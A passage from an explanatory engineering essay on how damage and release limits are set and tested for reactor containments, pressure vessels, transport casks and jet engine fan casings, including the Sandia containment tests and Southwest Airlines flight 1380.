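The first three limits concern the reaction between hot zirconium and steam, which leaves a brittle oxide on the metal and releases heat and hydrogen. If the metal gets hot enough, this heat speeds up the reaction until it runs away. Krištof cites experiments in which runaway began at about 1,370 to 1,430 degrees Celsius. In another test, adding water still easily controlled the reaction at 1,204 degrees. The temperature limit therefore leaves a margin of roughly 170 degrees. It is also 100 degrees Fahrenheit lower than the limit in the Atomic Energy Commission's interim rule of 1971.

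The oxidation limit is meant to keep the hot tubes from shattering when the emergency water arrives. The sudden cooling puts them under great stress, and they may shatter if oxidation has made them too brittle. The pieces could then fall to the bottom of the core and block the flow of water.

The hydrogen limit is far below the roughly 319 kilograms that burned inside the building at Three Mile Island. Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts with steam produces about 44 grams of hydrogen. In a core with an assumed round figure of 20 tonnes of cladding, a complete reaction would produce about 880 kilograms, and the limit would be about 1 percent of that, or 9 kilograms.

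These limits are meant to keep the damage from spreading to the next barrier, not to save the fuel, which the owner would have to scrap anyway. Krištof states the principle as two general rules: an accident should not turn into a more serious one unless something else fails independently, and it should not disable the systems needed to deal with it.

Regulators oversee some damage as well as release. An owner can choose how much to spend on protecting a turbine, but the state of the fuel affects everyone nearby. In Krištof's account, the designer typically proposes the limits on temperatures and pressures, and the regulator has to approve them. The limits on releases and doses usually come from legislation.

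Those dose limits also rise with the severity of the accident. Krištof gives typical limits of about 0.1 millisieverts a year for normal operation, 1 to 5 millisieverts for a design basis accident and 10 to 100 millisieverts for a severe accident (1 millisievert is 100 millirem). The limit for a design basis accident is low enough that nobody outside the plant should need to evacuate. For comparison, people in Europe receive 1.5 to 7.5 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

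The US limit looks far more lenient. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary of Part 53, gives the limit as 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours at the exclusion area, the land around the plant that the operator controls. That is at least 50 times Krištof's range for the same class of accident. Even at Three Mile Island, someone at the site boundary would have received less than 1/250 of that limit.

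But a dose limit means little without the assumptions behind it. Krištof notes that the appropriate figure for severe accidents depends strongly on how long people are exposed, how the radiation reaches them, what they eat and the weather. The size of the assumed release matters just as much. The older US rules also use 25 rem, but they apply it to the substantial release that designers must assume. A lenient limit can require more of the building than a strict one if the assumed release is severe enough.

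### Service levels for pressure parts

For pipes, vessels, pumps and valves, the nuclear section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code defines four "service levels", each with its own stress limits. Under the code, the designer decides which loads belong to which level. The NRC's *ASME Code Class 1, 2, and 3 Components and Component Supports* (2014), part of its reviewers' manual, sets out the pairings of loads and service levels that the agency accepts.

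| Level | Loads on the part | What the limits allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal operation | No damage |
| B | Expected disturbances, operating basis earthquake | No damage that needs repair |
| C | A small pipe break | Large local deformation, which may need repair |
| D | A major pipe break together with the largest design earthquake | Gross deformation, which may make the part scrap |

Even at Level D, the part must hold its pressure. A pipe may bend or partly flatten, and the owner may have to throw it away, but it should not burst.

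A pipe can flatten without leaking and still become too narrow to carry enough water. The NRC warns reviewers that parts stressed to Level C or D may not keep their shape or deliver their rated flow, and gives the emergency core cooling system as an example. After a major pipe break, the plant is in a "faulted" condition, which normally goes with Level D. Because the emergency cooling has to run for a long time in that condition, the NRC accepts Level D for it only if the applicant also shows that the system will work.

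For pumps and valves that have to move, the NRC wants the stress in their casings to stay within the elastic limit, the point up to which metal springs back to its original shape. Their supports may need deformation limits too, because an undamaged pump on a bent support may not turn. As with dams, deformation is acceptable only in parts that have to hold but not act.

Engineers grade the containment building's strength and tightness separately. The IAEA's *Design of the Reactor Containment and Associated Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* has two levels for each. At the stricter level of strength, the structure returns fully to its original shape, while at the other, small permanent deformations are possible in places. At the stricter level of tightness, the building leaks less than its design value, while at the other it may leak somewhat more, as long as engineers can estimate how much.

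The principle of accepting damage but not release also applies to the last barrier, the containment building. In a design basis accident, the building must meet the stricter level for both damage and leakage. In a more severe accident that does not seriously damage the fuel, it may deform a little, but its leakage must stay below the design value.

If the core melts, the IAEA relaxes both requirements. The building may then leak more than its design value, even though this is the accident that fills it with the most radioactive material. A separate limit partly makes up for this by requiring the total release to be small enough that measures such as evacuation and sheltering remain limited in area and duration. There must also be time to carry them out.

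### Stating how much may escape

The US design criteria require an "essentially leak-tight" containment, which is open to interpretation. A containment building is never perfectly tight, because it needs doors for people and openings for pipes and cables. Designers therefore specify a leak rate, usually as the percentage of the building's air that may escape in a day at the design pressure.

A leak rate is a useful limit because engineers can pressurize the finished building and measure how much it leaks. Designing a building to meet a given leak rate is harder. The IAEA describes this as "not a straightforward or purely quantitative process", because the leak rate depends on factors such as seal materials, the number of openings and the quality of construction.

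A leak rate also doesn't measure what is in the air that leaks. If all 64 million curies of iodine-131 in the Three Mile Island core had been floating in the building, and the building had leaked 0.1 per cent of its air in a day, about 64,000 curies would have escaped on the first day. Fewer than 20 curies escaped in the whole accident, largely because so little of the iodine stayed in the air.

A dose limit takes account of all this, along with filters, wind and distance, and is closer to what the neighbours care about. But the dose from a hypothetical accident can only be calculated, and an optimistic assumption anywhere in that long calculation will make the building look better than it is. The IAEA recommends using both kinds of limit, together with a separate one for leaks that bypass the filters.

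Because a cask for transporting radioactive material has no fixed site, the international transport regulations limit how much material may escape from it rather than the dose at a site boundary. After the prescribed accident tests, a cask may lose no more than an amount called A2 in one week, or ten times that amount for krypton-85. A2 differs for each radioactive substance and is the most that a shipper may put, in ordinary form, into a package not built to survive a severe accident. For caesium-137, A2 is 0.6 terabecquerels, while Krištof gives 100 terabecquerels of the same substance as an example of a release limit for a severe reactor accident.

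Regulators set the A2 values by calculating how much of each substance could escape from a broken package before someone nearby received a dose of about 50 millisieverts. That calculation already accounts for people and places, so cask designers can work with a quantity they can test for.

"No uncontrolled release of water" is the least numerical of these limits. It permits seepage through cracks, and even emptying the whole reservoir if operators keep the flow within what the river can carry. This works for dams because water does little harm until the river floods. Regulators assume that radiation can do harm at any level, so they need numerical limits for reactors and casks.

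### Functional containment

All the reactor limits described so far assume a containment building, but Part 53 does not. According to Morgan Lewis, it omits the older design criteria, including the one requiring a leak-tight barrier, and allows applicants to use "functional containment", a set of barriers that together keep a release within the dose limit, even if none could do so alone.

The usual example is a reactor cooled by helium gas. Its fuel is uranium grains, each coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide to make a particle about a millimetre across. The coating acts as a tiny pressure vessel. The particles sit inside graphite, the graphite inside the sealed helium circuit, and the circuit inside a building that may be far from airtight.

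Suppose that 1 part in 10,000 of some radioactive substance gets out of the particles in an accident, that the graphite lets through a tenth of this, and that the circuit and building together let through a tenth of what remains. The share that reaches the outside is

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000.

Designers of these reactors argue that an airtight building could even be a disadvantage. If the helium circuit broke, pressurized helium would fill the building while the fuel was still intact. Fuel that heated up over the following days might release some radioactive material, which the trapped helium would push out through any leak. Letting the fairly clean helium out at the start would remove that pressure.

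The argument against this approach is mainly that its containment is harder to prove. Engineers can pressurise one building and measure its leakage, but a core may contain billions of coated particles, and they can test only samples. They have to trust that the factory made the rest equally well. The multiplication above also leaves out common-cause failures. Severe overheating, for instance, could damage the coatings and drive material out of the graphite at the same time.

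Functional containment also changes which damage is acceptable. In a water-cooled reactor, the owner can accept the loss of the fuel because a containment building surrounds it. If the fuel coating is the main barrier, damage to the fuel lets radioactive material past that barrier, so the fuel's damage limit has to be nearly as strict as a containment limit. The owner can still accept losing other equipment, such as the helium circuit or the turbine.

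### A vessel that must survive an explosion

The saving from accepting damage is easiest to calculate for a single steel vessel. Suppose a chemical plant keeps hydrogen in a cylinder at 20 degrees Celsius and 2 bar absolute, about 1 bar above atmospheric pressure. Air could get in during maintenance, and a spark could then ignite the mixture.

Schmidt, in *Containing Hydrogen Deflagrations*, fitted a formula to published experiments on such explosions. For the worst mixture, about 30 per cent hydrogen, the pressure rises by a factor of

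1 + 2,050/T,

where T is the starting temperature in kelvins. At 20 degrees Celsius, or 293 kelvins, the factor is 8. The pressure in the cylinder would therefore reach 16 bar absolute, or 15 bar above the atmosphere.

A vessel rated for 15 bar in everyday use would be the safest choice, but Schmidt considers this overly conservative. NFPA 69, the explosion prevention standard of the US National Fire Protection Association, allows two cheaper options. *Protected Enclosure Pressure Resistance Requirements*, published by Powder & Bulk Solids, explains that the explosion pressure may be up to two-thirds of the vessel's yield strength if the owner wants no deformation, or up to two-thirds of its ultimate strength if the owner can tolerate deformation. Yield strength is the stress at which steel starts to stretch permanently, and ultimate strength is the most stress it can bear before it breaks.

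Both choices lead to the same formula:

design pressure = 1.5 × explosion pressure ÷ F.

F is the relevant strength of the steel divided by the stress that the design code allows in normal use. One common vessel steel has a yield strength of 262 megapascals, an ultimate strength of 483 and an allowable stress of 138. F is therefore 1.9 for yielding and 3.5 for breaking. The two design pressures are

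no deformation: 1.5 × 15 ÷ 1.9 = 11.8 bar,

deformation but no rupture: 1.5 × 15 ÷ 3.5 = 6.4 bar.

The wall of a thin cylinder needs a thickness of roughly its design pressure times its diameter, divided by twice the allowable stress. For a cylinder 2 metres across, this gives:

| Criterion | Design pressure | Wall thickness | Stress during the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion stays within the everyday rating | 15 bar | 10.9 mm | 138 MPa |
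| No permanent deformation | 11.8 bar | 8.6 mm | 175 MPa |
| Deformation but no rupture | 6.4 bar | 4.7 mm | 322 MPa |

In the last row, the stress in the steel goes well past its yield strength of 262 megapascals, so the vessel bulges and the owner has to replace it. If the cylinder is 4 metres long, its wall weighs about 0.9 tonnes instead of the 1.7 tonnes needed to prevent deformation. Accepting damage saves 46 per cent of the steel, not counting the ends, the welds and any allowance for rust.

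The percentage saved depends on the steel, because it equals one minus the ratio of yield strength to ultimate strength. If a steel yields at 90 per cent of its ultimate strength, the saving is only 10 per cent, because such a steel stretches little before it breaks.

Whether the thinner vessel saves money depends on how often explosions happen. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 a year, the vessel has about a 3 per cent chance of needing replacement over a 30-year life. The owner would compare the cost of the extra steel with 3 per cent of the combined cost of a new vessel and lost production. If an explosion were likely every ten years, the thicker wall would probably be cheaper.

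However, a vessel can leak without rupturing. Schmidt estimates what happens to vessels at various multiples of their maximum working pressure. He expects no harm up to about 1.3 times, the usual test pressure for newer vessels. Above 2 times, the gaskets that seal the joints will almost certainly leak, and permanent deformation is a real possibility. Above 3 times, the vessel will almost certainly tear open.

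If each vessel's working limit equals its design pressure, the explosion pressure reaches about 1.3 times that limit in the vessel designed not to deform and about 2.3 times in the thinner one. The thinner vessel should hold together, but it would very probably leak at its joints. That may be acceptable if the blast and flying metal are the only danger. If the contents are toxic, the owner has saved steel by giving up containment. Designing the joints to a stricter standard than the wall, as dam engineers do with gates, would fix this.

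The thinner vessel also relies on its steel stretching before it breaks. Schmidt warns that hydrogen can diffuse into metal and make it crack suddenly at stresses below its yield strength. A vessel weakened this way might shatter in the explosion instead of bulging, so the owner of a hydrogen vessel would have to choose a resistant material before using the larger value of F.

Schmidt's multiples also do not apply to every vessel. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that the ratio between a vessel's bursting pressure and its maximum allowable pressure depends mostly on the design code, and that one code can allow twice as much stress as another. A vessel built to a code that allows higher stress has a thinner wall for the same pressure rating, so it could burst at a multiple that another vessel would survive.

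## Calculating and testing whether containment holds

Designers calculate the pressure an accident would produce inside a reactor building and compare it with the pressure the structure should withstand, because they cannot pressurise the finished building until it bursts. Researchers have checked some of these calculations by destroying scale models.

### Pressure after a large pipe break

Suppose the largest pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaks, and 250 tonnes of water escape into a building holding 60,000 cubic metres of air. The water starts at about 315 °C and stays liquid only because the circuit keeps it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Once it escapes, part of it turns to steam. The steam, the air and the remaining water then reach the same temperature.

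Seoul National University teaches students to find that temperature by trial and error. They guess a value, work out how much energy the building's contents would need to reach it, and adjust the guess until this matches the energy available. Each kilogram of the escaping water carries about 1,400 kilojoules more than water at 0 °C, so the energy available is

250,000 kg × 1,400 kJ/kg = 350 gigajoules (GJ).

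Take 135 °C as the guess. Published tables of the properties of steam show that a cubic metre of space above water at 135 °C holds 1.72 kg of it, so the building would hold 103 tonnes. The energy needed has three parts:

- 142 GJ for all 250 tonnes of water to be at 135 °C as liquid
- 204 GJ to turn 103 tonnes of it into steam
- 5 GJ to warm 69 tonnes of air from 30 °C

The total is 351 GJ, so the guess is almost exactly right. Other guesses miss by more:

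| Final temperature | Steam | Energy needed | Pressure (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 67 tonnes | 267 GJ | 3.3 bar |
| 130 °C | 90 tonnes | 320 GJ | 4.0 bar |
| 135 °C | 103 tonnes | 351 GJ | 4.5 bar |
| 140 °C | 118 tonnes | 384 GJ | 5.0 bar |

The pressure is the sum of what the steam and the air exert separately. Steam above water at 135 °C exerts 3.13 bar. The air began at 1 bar and 303 kelvins, and its pressure rises in proportion to its temperature:

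3.13 + 1.00 × 408/303 = 4.48 bar.

A comparable exercise, BYU's *Homework 10*, from Brigham Young University, has a peak of 5.2 bar for its example plant.

Decay heat would then raise the pressure further. If it is a steady 30 megawatts, 1 per cent of the full output of a 3,000-megawatt reactor, and nothing removes it from the building, it adds 108 GJ an hour. Repeating the energy balance gives 150 °C and 6.2 bar after one hour, and 162 °C and 8.0 bar after two. A building designed for 3.9 bar above atmospheric pressure (4.9 bar absolute) would exceed its design pressure after about a quarter of an hour. The early rise could be faster in practice, because decay heat takes some hours to fall to 1 per cent of full output.

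### Heat the simple calculation leaves out

The largest omission is the heat the walls absorb. BYU's *Lecture 22 notes* list it among the effects students should neglect, along with heat from the reaction between zirconium and water. Real walls begin at about 30 °C, and steam condenses on them.

The heat absorbed by thick concrete grows with the square root of time. Suppose the building has 10,000 square metres of bare concrete inside and the steam holds its surface at 135 °C. With typical concrete properties, the concrete would absorb about 16 GJ in the first minute, which would lower the first pressure peak by roughly a quarter of a bar. In the first hour it would absorb about 125 GJ, more than the 108 GJ from the core.

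So for a while the walls could absorb decay heat as fast as the core produced it. But after four hours they would have absorbed only about 250 GJ, while the core would have produced 432 GJ. Paint, or a gap behind a steel lining, would slow the absorption further. Walls can delay the rise in pressure, but something else eventually has to carry the heat out of the building.

The simple calculation also leaves out the heat that the emergency cooling water can absorb. Warming 1,000 tonnes of it from 30 to 135 °C would take about 440 GJ, or four hours of the core's output.

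Other omissions make the result too low. In *Energy sources in case of a large-break LOCA in a typical PWR*, a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Buongiorno (2007) asks students to add the energy stored in the steam generators and the energy from two reactions: water reacting with 75 per cent of the zirconium cladding, and the resulting hydrogen burning. For a core with 20 tonnes of cladding, the first reaction would release about 100 GJ and the second about 80 GJ. Together they would add half as much energy again as the hot water brought in. If the emergency cooling keeps the cladding reaction below the 1 per cent limit for a design basis accident, that reaction releases less than 2 GJ. A building sized for the pipe break alone therefore depends on the core staying mostly intact.

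Designers calculate the pressure over time with computer programs that model the walls, and they choose pessimistic inputs. For the EPR, a large modern reactor, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* assumes that the reactor is running at 102 per cent power and that outside electricity fails. It also assumes that one emergency diesel generator is lost to a single failure and another to maintenance. The analysts deliberately understate the building's volume and the rate at which heat passes from the air to the water.

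In the simple calculation, a building 10 per cent smaller would reach 4.8 bar instead of 4.5. Pessimistic assumptions like this protect against modest errors in the inputs, but not against the loss of every diesel generator.

### Testing model buildings to failure

In the early 1980s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, concluded that there was too little evidence to trust calculations of when a containment would fail. With money from the NRC, and later from Japan, they spent two decades pressurising model containments until they leaked or burst. Hessheimer and Dameron (2006) review the results in *Containment Integrity Research at Sandia National Laboratories*.

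A small model can represent a large building because the stress in a cylinder's wall depends on the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. The same pressure therefore produces the same stress in a model with a quarter of the radius and a quarter of the wall thickness. The models also had to include hatches, pipe openings, stiffeners and welds, since failures tend to start there.

The four largest models gave these results, with pressures measured above atmospheric:

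| Model | Design pressure | Leak began at | Burst at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1:8 scale (1984) | 2.7 bar | No measured leak before bursting | 4.9 × design |
| Reinforced concrete, 1:6 scale (1987) | 3.2 bar | About 3 × design | Did not burst |
| Steel, 1:10 scale with 1:4 wall thickness (1996) | 7.8 bar | About 6 × design | Did not burst |
| Prestressed concrete, 1:4 scale (2000 and 2001) | 3.9 bar | 2.4 to 2.5 × design | 3.6 × design |

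Hessheimer and Dameron also give 4.5 for the first steel model in one passage, but the pressures they report support 4.9.

The prestressed model had a concrete wall squeezed by steel cables, called tendons, with a thin steel liner to keep it airtight. At 2.5 times the design pressure, the model leaked 1.63 per cent of its gas a day, probably through a tear near the equipment hatch. The researchers kept adding nitrogen until, at 3.3 times the design pressure, it escaped as fast as they could supply it. The concrete and tendons were almost undamaged.

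A year later they sealed the inside with a rubbery membrane, filled most of the model with water and raised the pressure again. The tendons began to snap, and the wall burst at 3.63 times the design pressure. The membrane made this test possible by suppressing the leak, so the higher figure measures the strength of the wall, not the pressure at which the model stopped containing gas.

The same damage, scaled up, would also leak a smaller percentage of the gas in a full-size building. If the tear were four times as long and four times as wide, 16 times as much gas would pass through it, but the building would hold 64 times as much. The building would therefore lose about 0.4 per cent a day, which is still four times a leak rate of 0.1 per cent.

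Steel and concrete models failed differently. The steel model of 1984 tore beside a hatch and burst, throwing pieces more than 450 metres. In the reinforced concrete model, the liner tore and gas escaped through cracks in the concrete, which relieved the pressure. The second steel model also leaked without bursting, but it had expanded against an outer structure that supported it. A leak is usually better than a burst for people living nearby because it releases the contents more slowly. Hessheimer and Dameron say it is still uncertain whether a leaking containment would keep leaking steadily or eventually burst.

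Tests elsewhere were less reassuring than these margins above design pressure. A 1:12 model in India, with a coating of vinyl paint and no steel liner, cracked and leaked at 78 per cent of its design pressure. Hessheimer and Dameron treat even the Sandia results as an upper limit on the strength of real buildings, which have more openings and awkward details where a tear could start.

### How good the predictions were

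Before the prestressed test, 17 organisations predicted the result from the same drawings and material data. Their predictions of how the wall would stretch agreed closely up to about 2.5 times the design pressure. Those that expected a steel part to break predicted failure at 3.6 times the design pressure, on average. This was very close to the pressure at which the sealed model burst, but the unsealed model had begun leaking at a much lower pressure.

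Sandia's own analysts correctly predicted that the liner would tear near the equipment hatch, but their predicted failure pressure, 3.2 times the design pressure, was too high. A more detailed analysis of the liner after the test lowered the estimate only to 2.8 times. For the 1984 steel model, analysts had expected the hatch to deform and leak, but the whole vessel burst first.

The calculations were therefore much better at predicting how a wall would stretch than where it would first leak gas, although a containment limit concerns leakage. An analyst who knows the strength of the wall may still miss a weld or a badly placed stiffener, and may not have accurate construction records for an existing building.

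Small leaks were also hard to measure. At 1.5 times the design pressure, the instruments indicated a loss of about 0.5 per cent a day from the prestressed model, but the model had only expanded in the daytime heat. Hessheimer and Dameron conclude that leaks of around 0.1 per cent a day could not be measured accurately even on this well-instrumented model. A pressure test can therefore reveal a serious leak in a finished building, but it is less reliable for showing that leakage is below a very low limit.

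### Heat and ageing

The Sandia models were newly built, and the researchers tested them at outdoor temperatures with dry nitrogen or water. In an accident, hot steam would fill the building, weaken some materials and make the steel liner expand faster than the concrete behind it. The building might also move against the pipes that pass through its wall, but the models did not reproduce this movement. The researchers judged that heating the models would cost too much and that calculations could account for the effects.

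Eleven teams later repeated the calculations for the prestressed model with heat included. Most found that the failure pressure changed by less than 10 per cent, in either direction. Calculated failure pressures were lower for a realistic accident with a loss of power than for steam alone, and failures around the openings looked more likely. One Korean team calculated that the liner would tear at 4.1 bar in such an accident, barely above the design pressure. That result is an outlier, but the teams were using the same kind of analysis that had wrongly predicted the pressure at which a cold model would first leak.

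Age matters most for prestressed concrete. As the concrete dries and shrinks over decades, the tendons lose some of their tension, and cracks can open at a lower pressure. The French utility EDF built a one-third-scale containment called VeRCoRs to study this. Drying time is proportional to the square of the wall's thickness, so the model ages about nine times as fast as a real building. The *Book of abstracts vercors workshop 2018* (2018) describes pressure tests that represent a building when new and after 10 and 20 years.

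EDF also invited other organisations to predict how the model would behave. *Ageing and air leakage assessment of a nuclear reactor containment* reports that the model's structural behaviour and leakage were both difficult to predict. For an old building, periodic pressure tests are therefore better evidence than a calculation made when it was new. But those tests are also done cold, and at pressures well below those at which the Sandia models failed.

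### Dropping and burning a transport cask

Transport casks are small enough to test directly. The international transport regulations set four main accident tests for casks that carry highly radioactive material:

- **Drop.** The cask falls 9 metres onto a surface that does not give way, landing at the angle that does the most damage.
- **Puncture.** It falls 1 metre onto an upright steel bar 15 centimetres across.
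- **Fire.** Flames at 800 °C surround it for 30 minutes.
- **Immersion.** It spends eight hours under 15 metres of water. Designs for very large amounts of radioactivity must also withstand an hour at 200 metres.

The same cask goes through the drop, the puncture and then the fire, so it is already damaged when the fire test begins. The immersion test may use a separate cask. After the tests, the outside may be crushed and scorched, but any release of the contents must stay within the A2 limit.

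Designers often fit the ends of the cask with thick caps of wood or foam, which crush on impact. A cask that falls 9 metres lands at about 48 kilometres an hour. If the cap crushes by half a metre, the cask slows at an average of 18 times the acceleration of gravity. If it crushes by only 5 centimetres, the figure is 180. The deeper crush ruins the cap but cuts the average force on the lid, bolts and seals to a tenth.

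Soil or a road surface would yield and absorb much of the energy of an impact, so a cask could hit most real surfaces faster than the test speed of 48 kilometres an hour without suffering more damage. The fire test is harder to extend to other accidents. A cask that survives 30 minutes may not survive three hours, because heat keeps moving inwards towards the seals and the contents.

The regulations also let designers use scale models and calculations in place of full-size tests. A scale model suits the drop test better than the fire test, since heat penetrates a half-size cask in roughly a quarter of the time. Designers must justify separately that each substitute represents the real cask.

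### Releasing a fan blade on purpose

A fan blade that breaks off in flight carries a lot of energy. With assumed round figures, a 5-kilogram blade turning at 5,000 revolutions a minute, with its centre half a metre from the axis, moves at about 260 metres a second and has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 67 kilometres an hour.

US rules require the manufacturer to show by test that the engine can contain this failure. Engineers run an engine at its maximum permitted speed and release the most critical fan blade, usually with a small explosive charge at its root. The engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds, or until the damage shuts it down, without catching fire or breaking its mountings, but it does not have to run again.

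This is a demanding test of the casing around the fan. But in service the casing sits inside an outer housing called the nacelle, which includes the air inlet at the front and the hinged covers around the fan, known as the fan cowl. The casing can stop a blade and still pass a heavy load to the parts attached to it.

### Southwest Airlines flight 1380

On April 17, 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-700 as it climbed through about 32,000 feet after leaving New York. Pieces of the inlet and fan cowl came off. One piece hit the fuselage beside a window, knocking the window out and depressurizing the cabin. One of the 144 passengers died and eight had minor injuries. The crew landed in Philadelphia 17 minutes after the failure.

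The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the break to a fatigue crack in the blade's root. According to NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, the blade hit the casing and shattered, and some fragments flew forward into the inlet. The impact also sent a wave of deformation through the casing, which damaged the inlet where the two were joined.

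A fitting at the bottom of the fan cowl carried another load from the casing into the cowl. The cowl cracked, and the cracks broke the three latches that held its halves together. The damage beside the missing window matched part of one of those latches, so the object that struck there came from the cowl, not the blade.

The engine had passed its blade-release tests before it entered service, but the NTSB found that the accident differed from those tests in several ways. The fragments flew forward at a steeper angle and damaged the inlet more than in the tests or in Boeing's analysis. The cowl's designers had not accounted for the load through the bottom fitting, and the stresses in the cowl were higher than they had calculated. The blade had also struck the casing at a place critical to the cowl.

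A single test can easily miss such a place. Suppose a blade endangers the cowl only if it strikes within a particular 30-degree arc of the casing, and it is equally likely to come off at any angle. One randomly timed release would have an 11 in 12 chance of missing the arc. The manufacturer would need to destroy 27 engines to have a 90 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

Engineers therefore have to calculate which angles are dangerous, and then run tests to check the calculations. When regulators approved the engine and the aircraft in 1996 and 1997, the methods for calculating how engine and airframe would affect each other were less capable than today's.

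Another Southwest 737-700 had already lost a fan blade in August 2016, and part of the inlet made a hole in the fuselage. Nobody was hurt. RecallCheck's *BOEING 737-700* reproduces the official finding that the fragments had "traveled farther than expected into the inlet". The failure showed that real damage could go beyond what the tests had produced, so it was much stronger evidence about the inlet than another successful test would have been.

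### Changes since the accident

The NTSB issued seven recommendations, five of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They covered the strength of the 737's fan cowl and whether other engine and airframe combinations also had critical impact locations. The board wanted engine and aircraft manufacturers to work together to analyse these locations for all operating conditions, and to use the results in designing the nacelle.

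In July 2021, Boeing requested seven years to develop the changes and install them in the fleet. The FAA largely accepted that schedule, according to Aviation Week's *FAA and Boeing Agree On 737NG Nacelle Retrofit Plan*. Airlines must modify the inlet, fan cowl and exhaust nozzle by July 31, 2028, more than ten years after the passenger's death. When the FAA proposed the work, AVweb's *All 737NGs Need Nacelle Retrofit* reported that it would require about 90 hours and $7,650 per engine.

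The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) now requires the changes to the inlet. Airlines must fit new crushable spacers where the inlet meets the casing and replace certain fasteners. The spacers are meant to be destroyed so that the inlet stays attached. A companion FAA order covers the fan cowl. Airlines have until the end of 2029 to adopt measures against maintenance errors, including a redesigned latch to keep the cowl from opening in flight.

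Another reason the FAA gives for keeping the inlet attached is that an engine without it creates much more drag, which could cause the aircraft to run out of fuel on a long flight far from an airport. A blade-release test on the ground gives no direct evidence about this danger, which arises after the engine has stopped.

Until airlines finish the modifications, passengers depend more on inspectors finding cracks before a blade breaks. The blades on flight 1380 had completed 32,636 flights, according to the NTSB staff presentation *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019). The crack had probably begun before the blades' last overhaul in 2012, but inspectors missed it. They used a fluorescent dye that shows only cracks open to the surface.

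After the 2016 failure, the engine's manufacturer, CFM, introduced electrical and ultrasonic inspections, which had found 15 more cracked blades on separate engines by August 2019. *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed tougher inspections for 4,553 US engines in July 2026. These inspections would replace the programme the agency ordered in December 2018.

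## Deciding which other systems the containment may rely on

If nothing carried the heat away, a large reactor building could exceed its design pressure about 15 minutes after a major pipe break. Its designers therefore rely on steel and concrete and also on systems of pumps, sprays, coolers and valves. How strong the building must be depends on which of these systems they assume will work.

### The usual conditions

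A credited system in a US reactor normally has to meet three conditions. It must be safety-related, and its owner must show that it can withstand the accident it is meant to handle. It must work without grid power, because an earthquake or the reactor's own sudden shutdown can cut the connection. It must also satisfy the single failure criterion.

The General Design Criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include one criterion for emergency core cooling and another for removing heat from the containment building. Designers have to show that both functions would still work if one component failed, whether power came only from the plant's own generators or only from the grid.

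Designers usually guard against a single failure by duplicating equipment. If one pump can supply enough water, they install two, each with its own valves, controls and diesel generator. If the grid fails and one generator does not start, the other pump still runs. An owner who wants to repair a pump while the reactor is operating may need a third.

In theory, backup pumps greatly reduce the chance of losing all pumping. If each pump fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, two pumps both fail once in 10,000 demands, and all three fail once in a million.

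### What the conditions leave out

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the pump failures come from something that disables every pump at once, such as a flood or a batch of faulty switches. Two pumps then fail together about once in 1,700 demands. Adding a third pump reduces this only to about once in 2,000, because the same event disables it too. Both arrangements still satisfy the single failure criterion, which covers the failure of one component but not a single cause that disables several components.

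As early as 1964, the textbook *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* told designers and operators to "beware" of the label "independent", because a reactor has few completely independent parts. According to the book, almost every reactor accident up to then had involved three basic causes: a design flaw, a human error and an instrument problem. The Three Mile Island accident later fit this pattern. A rule that assumes one failure in addition to the initiating event is less severe than this combination.

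Conway (1967), the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, forwarded pages of the textbook to the AEC with a letter from Elizabeth Hogan, a critic of nuclear power. Hogan asked about fires at Indian Point 2, a reactor planned for a site north of New York City. The official safety evaluation had called a direct analysis of fires in the control and safety wiring "in practice, impossible", because a fire could cause too many different circuit faults. The evaluators searched the records for a fire that had damaged a reactor by causing a power surge, found none, and concluded that the design met the relevant criterion.

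In March 1975, a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire damaged hundreds of safety-related cables, according to the NRC, and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling. The power did not surge, so the Indian Point evaluators had not been wrong about the records. But they had searched only for power surges caused by fire and had not dealt with the possibility that a fire could disable many safety systems at once.

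The single failure criterion is also more lenient for passive components, such as pipes and tanks, than for active ones, such as pumps and valves that have to move. The NRC's definition of a single failure covers both, but a footnote dating from 1971 describes the conditions for assuming a passive failure in a fluid system as "under development", which they still are. In practice, designers usually assume that the emergency cooling pipes stay intact, and consider failures such as a leaking seal only in the later stages of an accident.

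A reasonable argument for this is that a pipe that has just passed its inspections is far less likely to break in the next few hours than a pump is to fail to start, and guarding against a break could mean installing a second complete set of pipes. But some passive parts serve every pump. After a pipe break, the emergency pumps eventually draw water from a sump, a low point where it collects, through screens that keep out debris. The NRC found in tests that fine particles of pipe insulation could come loose in the accident and clog these screens. Duplicate pumps would not help if they all drew from the same blocked sump.

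### How the containment came to depend on cooling

Until the mid-1960s, US regulators expected the containment building to hold no matter what happened to the core. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes it as their final independent line of defence. A 1965 draft of the General Design Criteria required the building to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

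The first serious doubt was about the reactor vessel. In 1965 the ACRS, the expert panel that advised the AEC, was reviewing a second reactor for the Dresden site in Illinois. The reactor would be larger than any the AEC had licensed, and the panel asked what would happen if its vessel burst. A representative of General Electric, the manufacturer, thought the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

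The ACRS considered such a break very unlikely but still wanted designers to limit its consequences. A spokesman for one vessel manufacturer said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". The AEC tightened its standards for making and inspecting vessels but did not require containment buildings that could survive a vessel bursting. The containment therefore already relied on one very large passive component, the vessel, staying intact.

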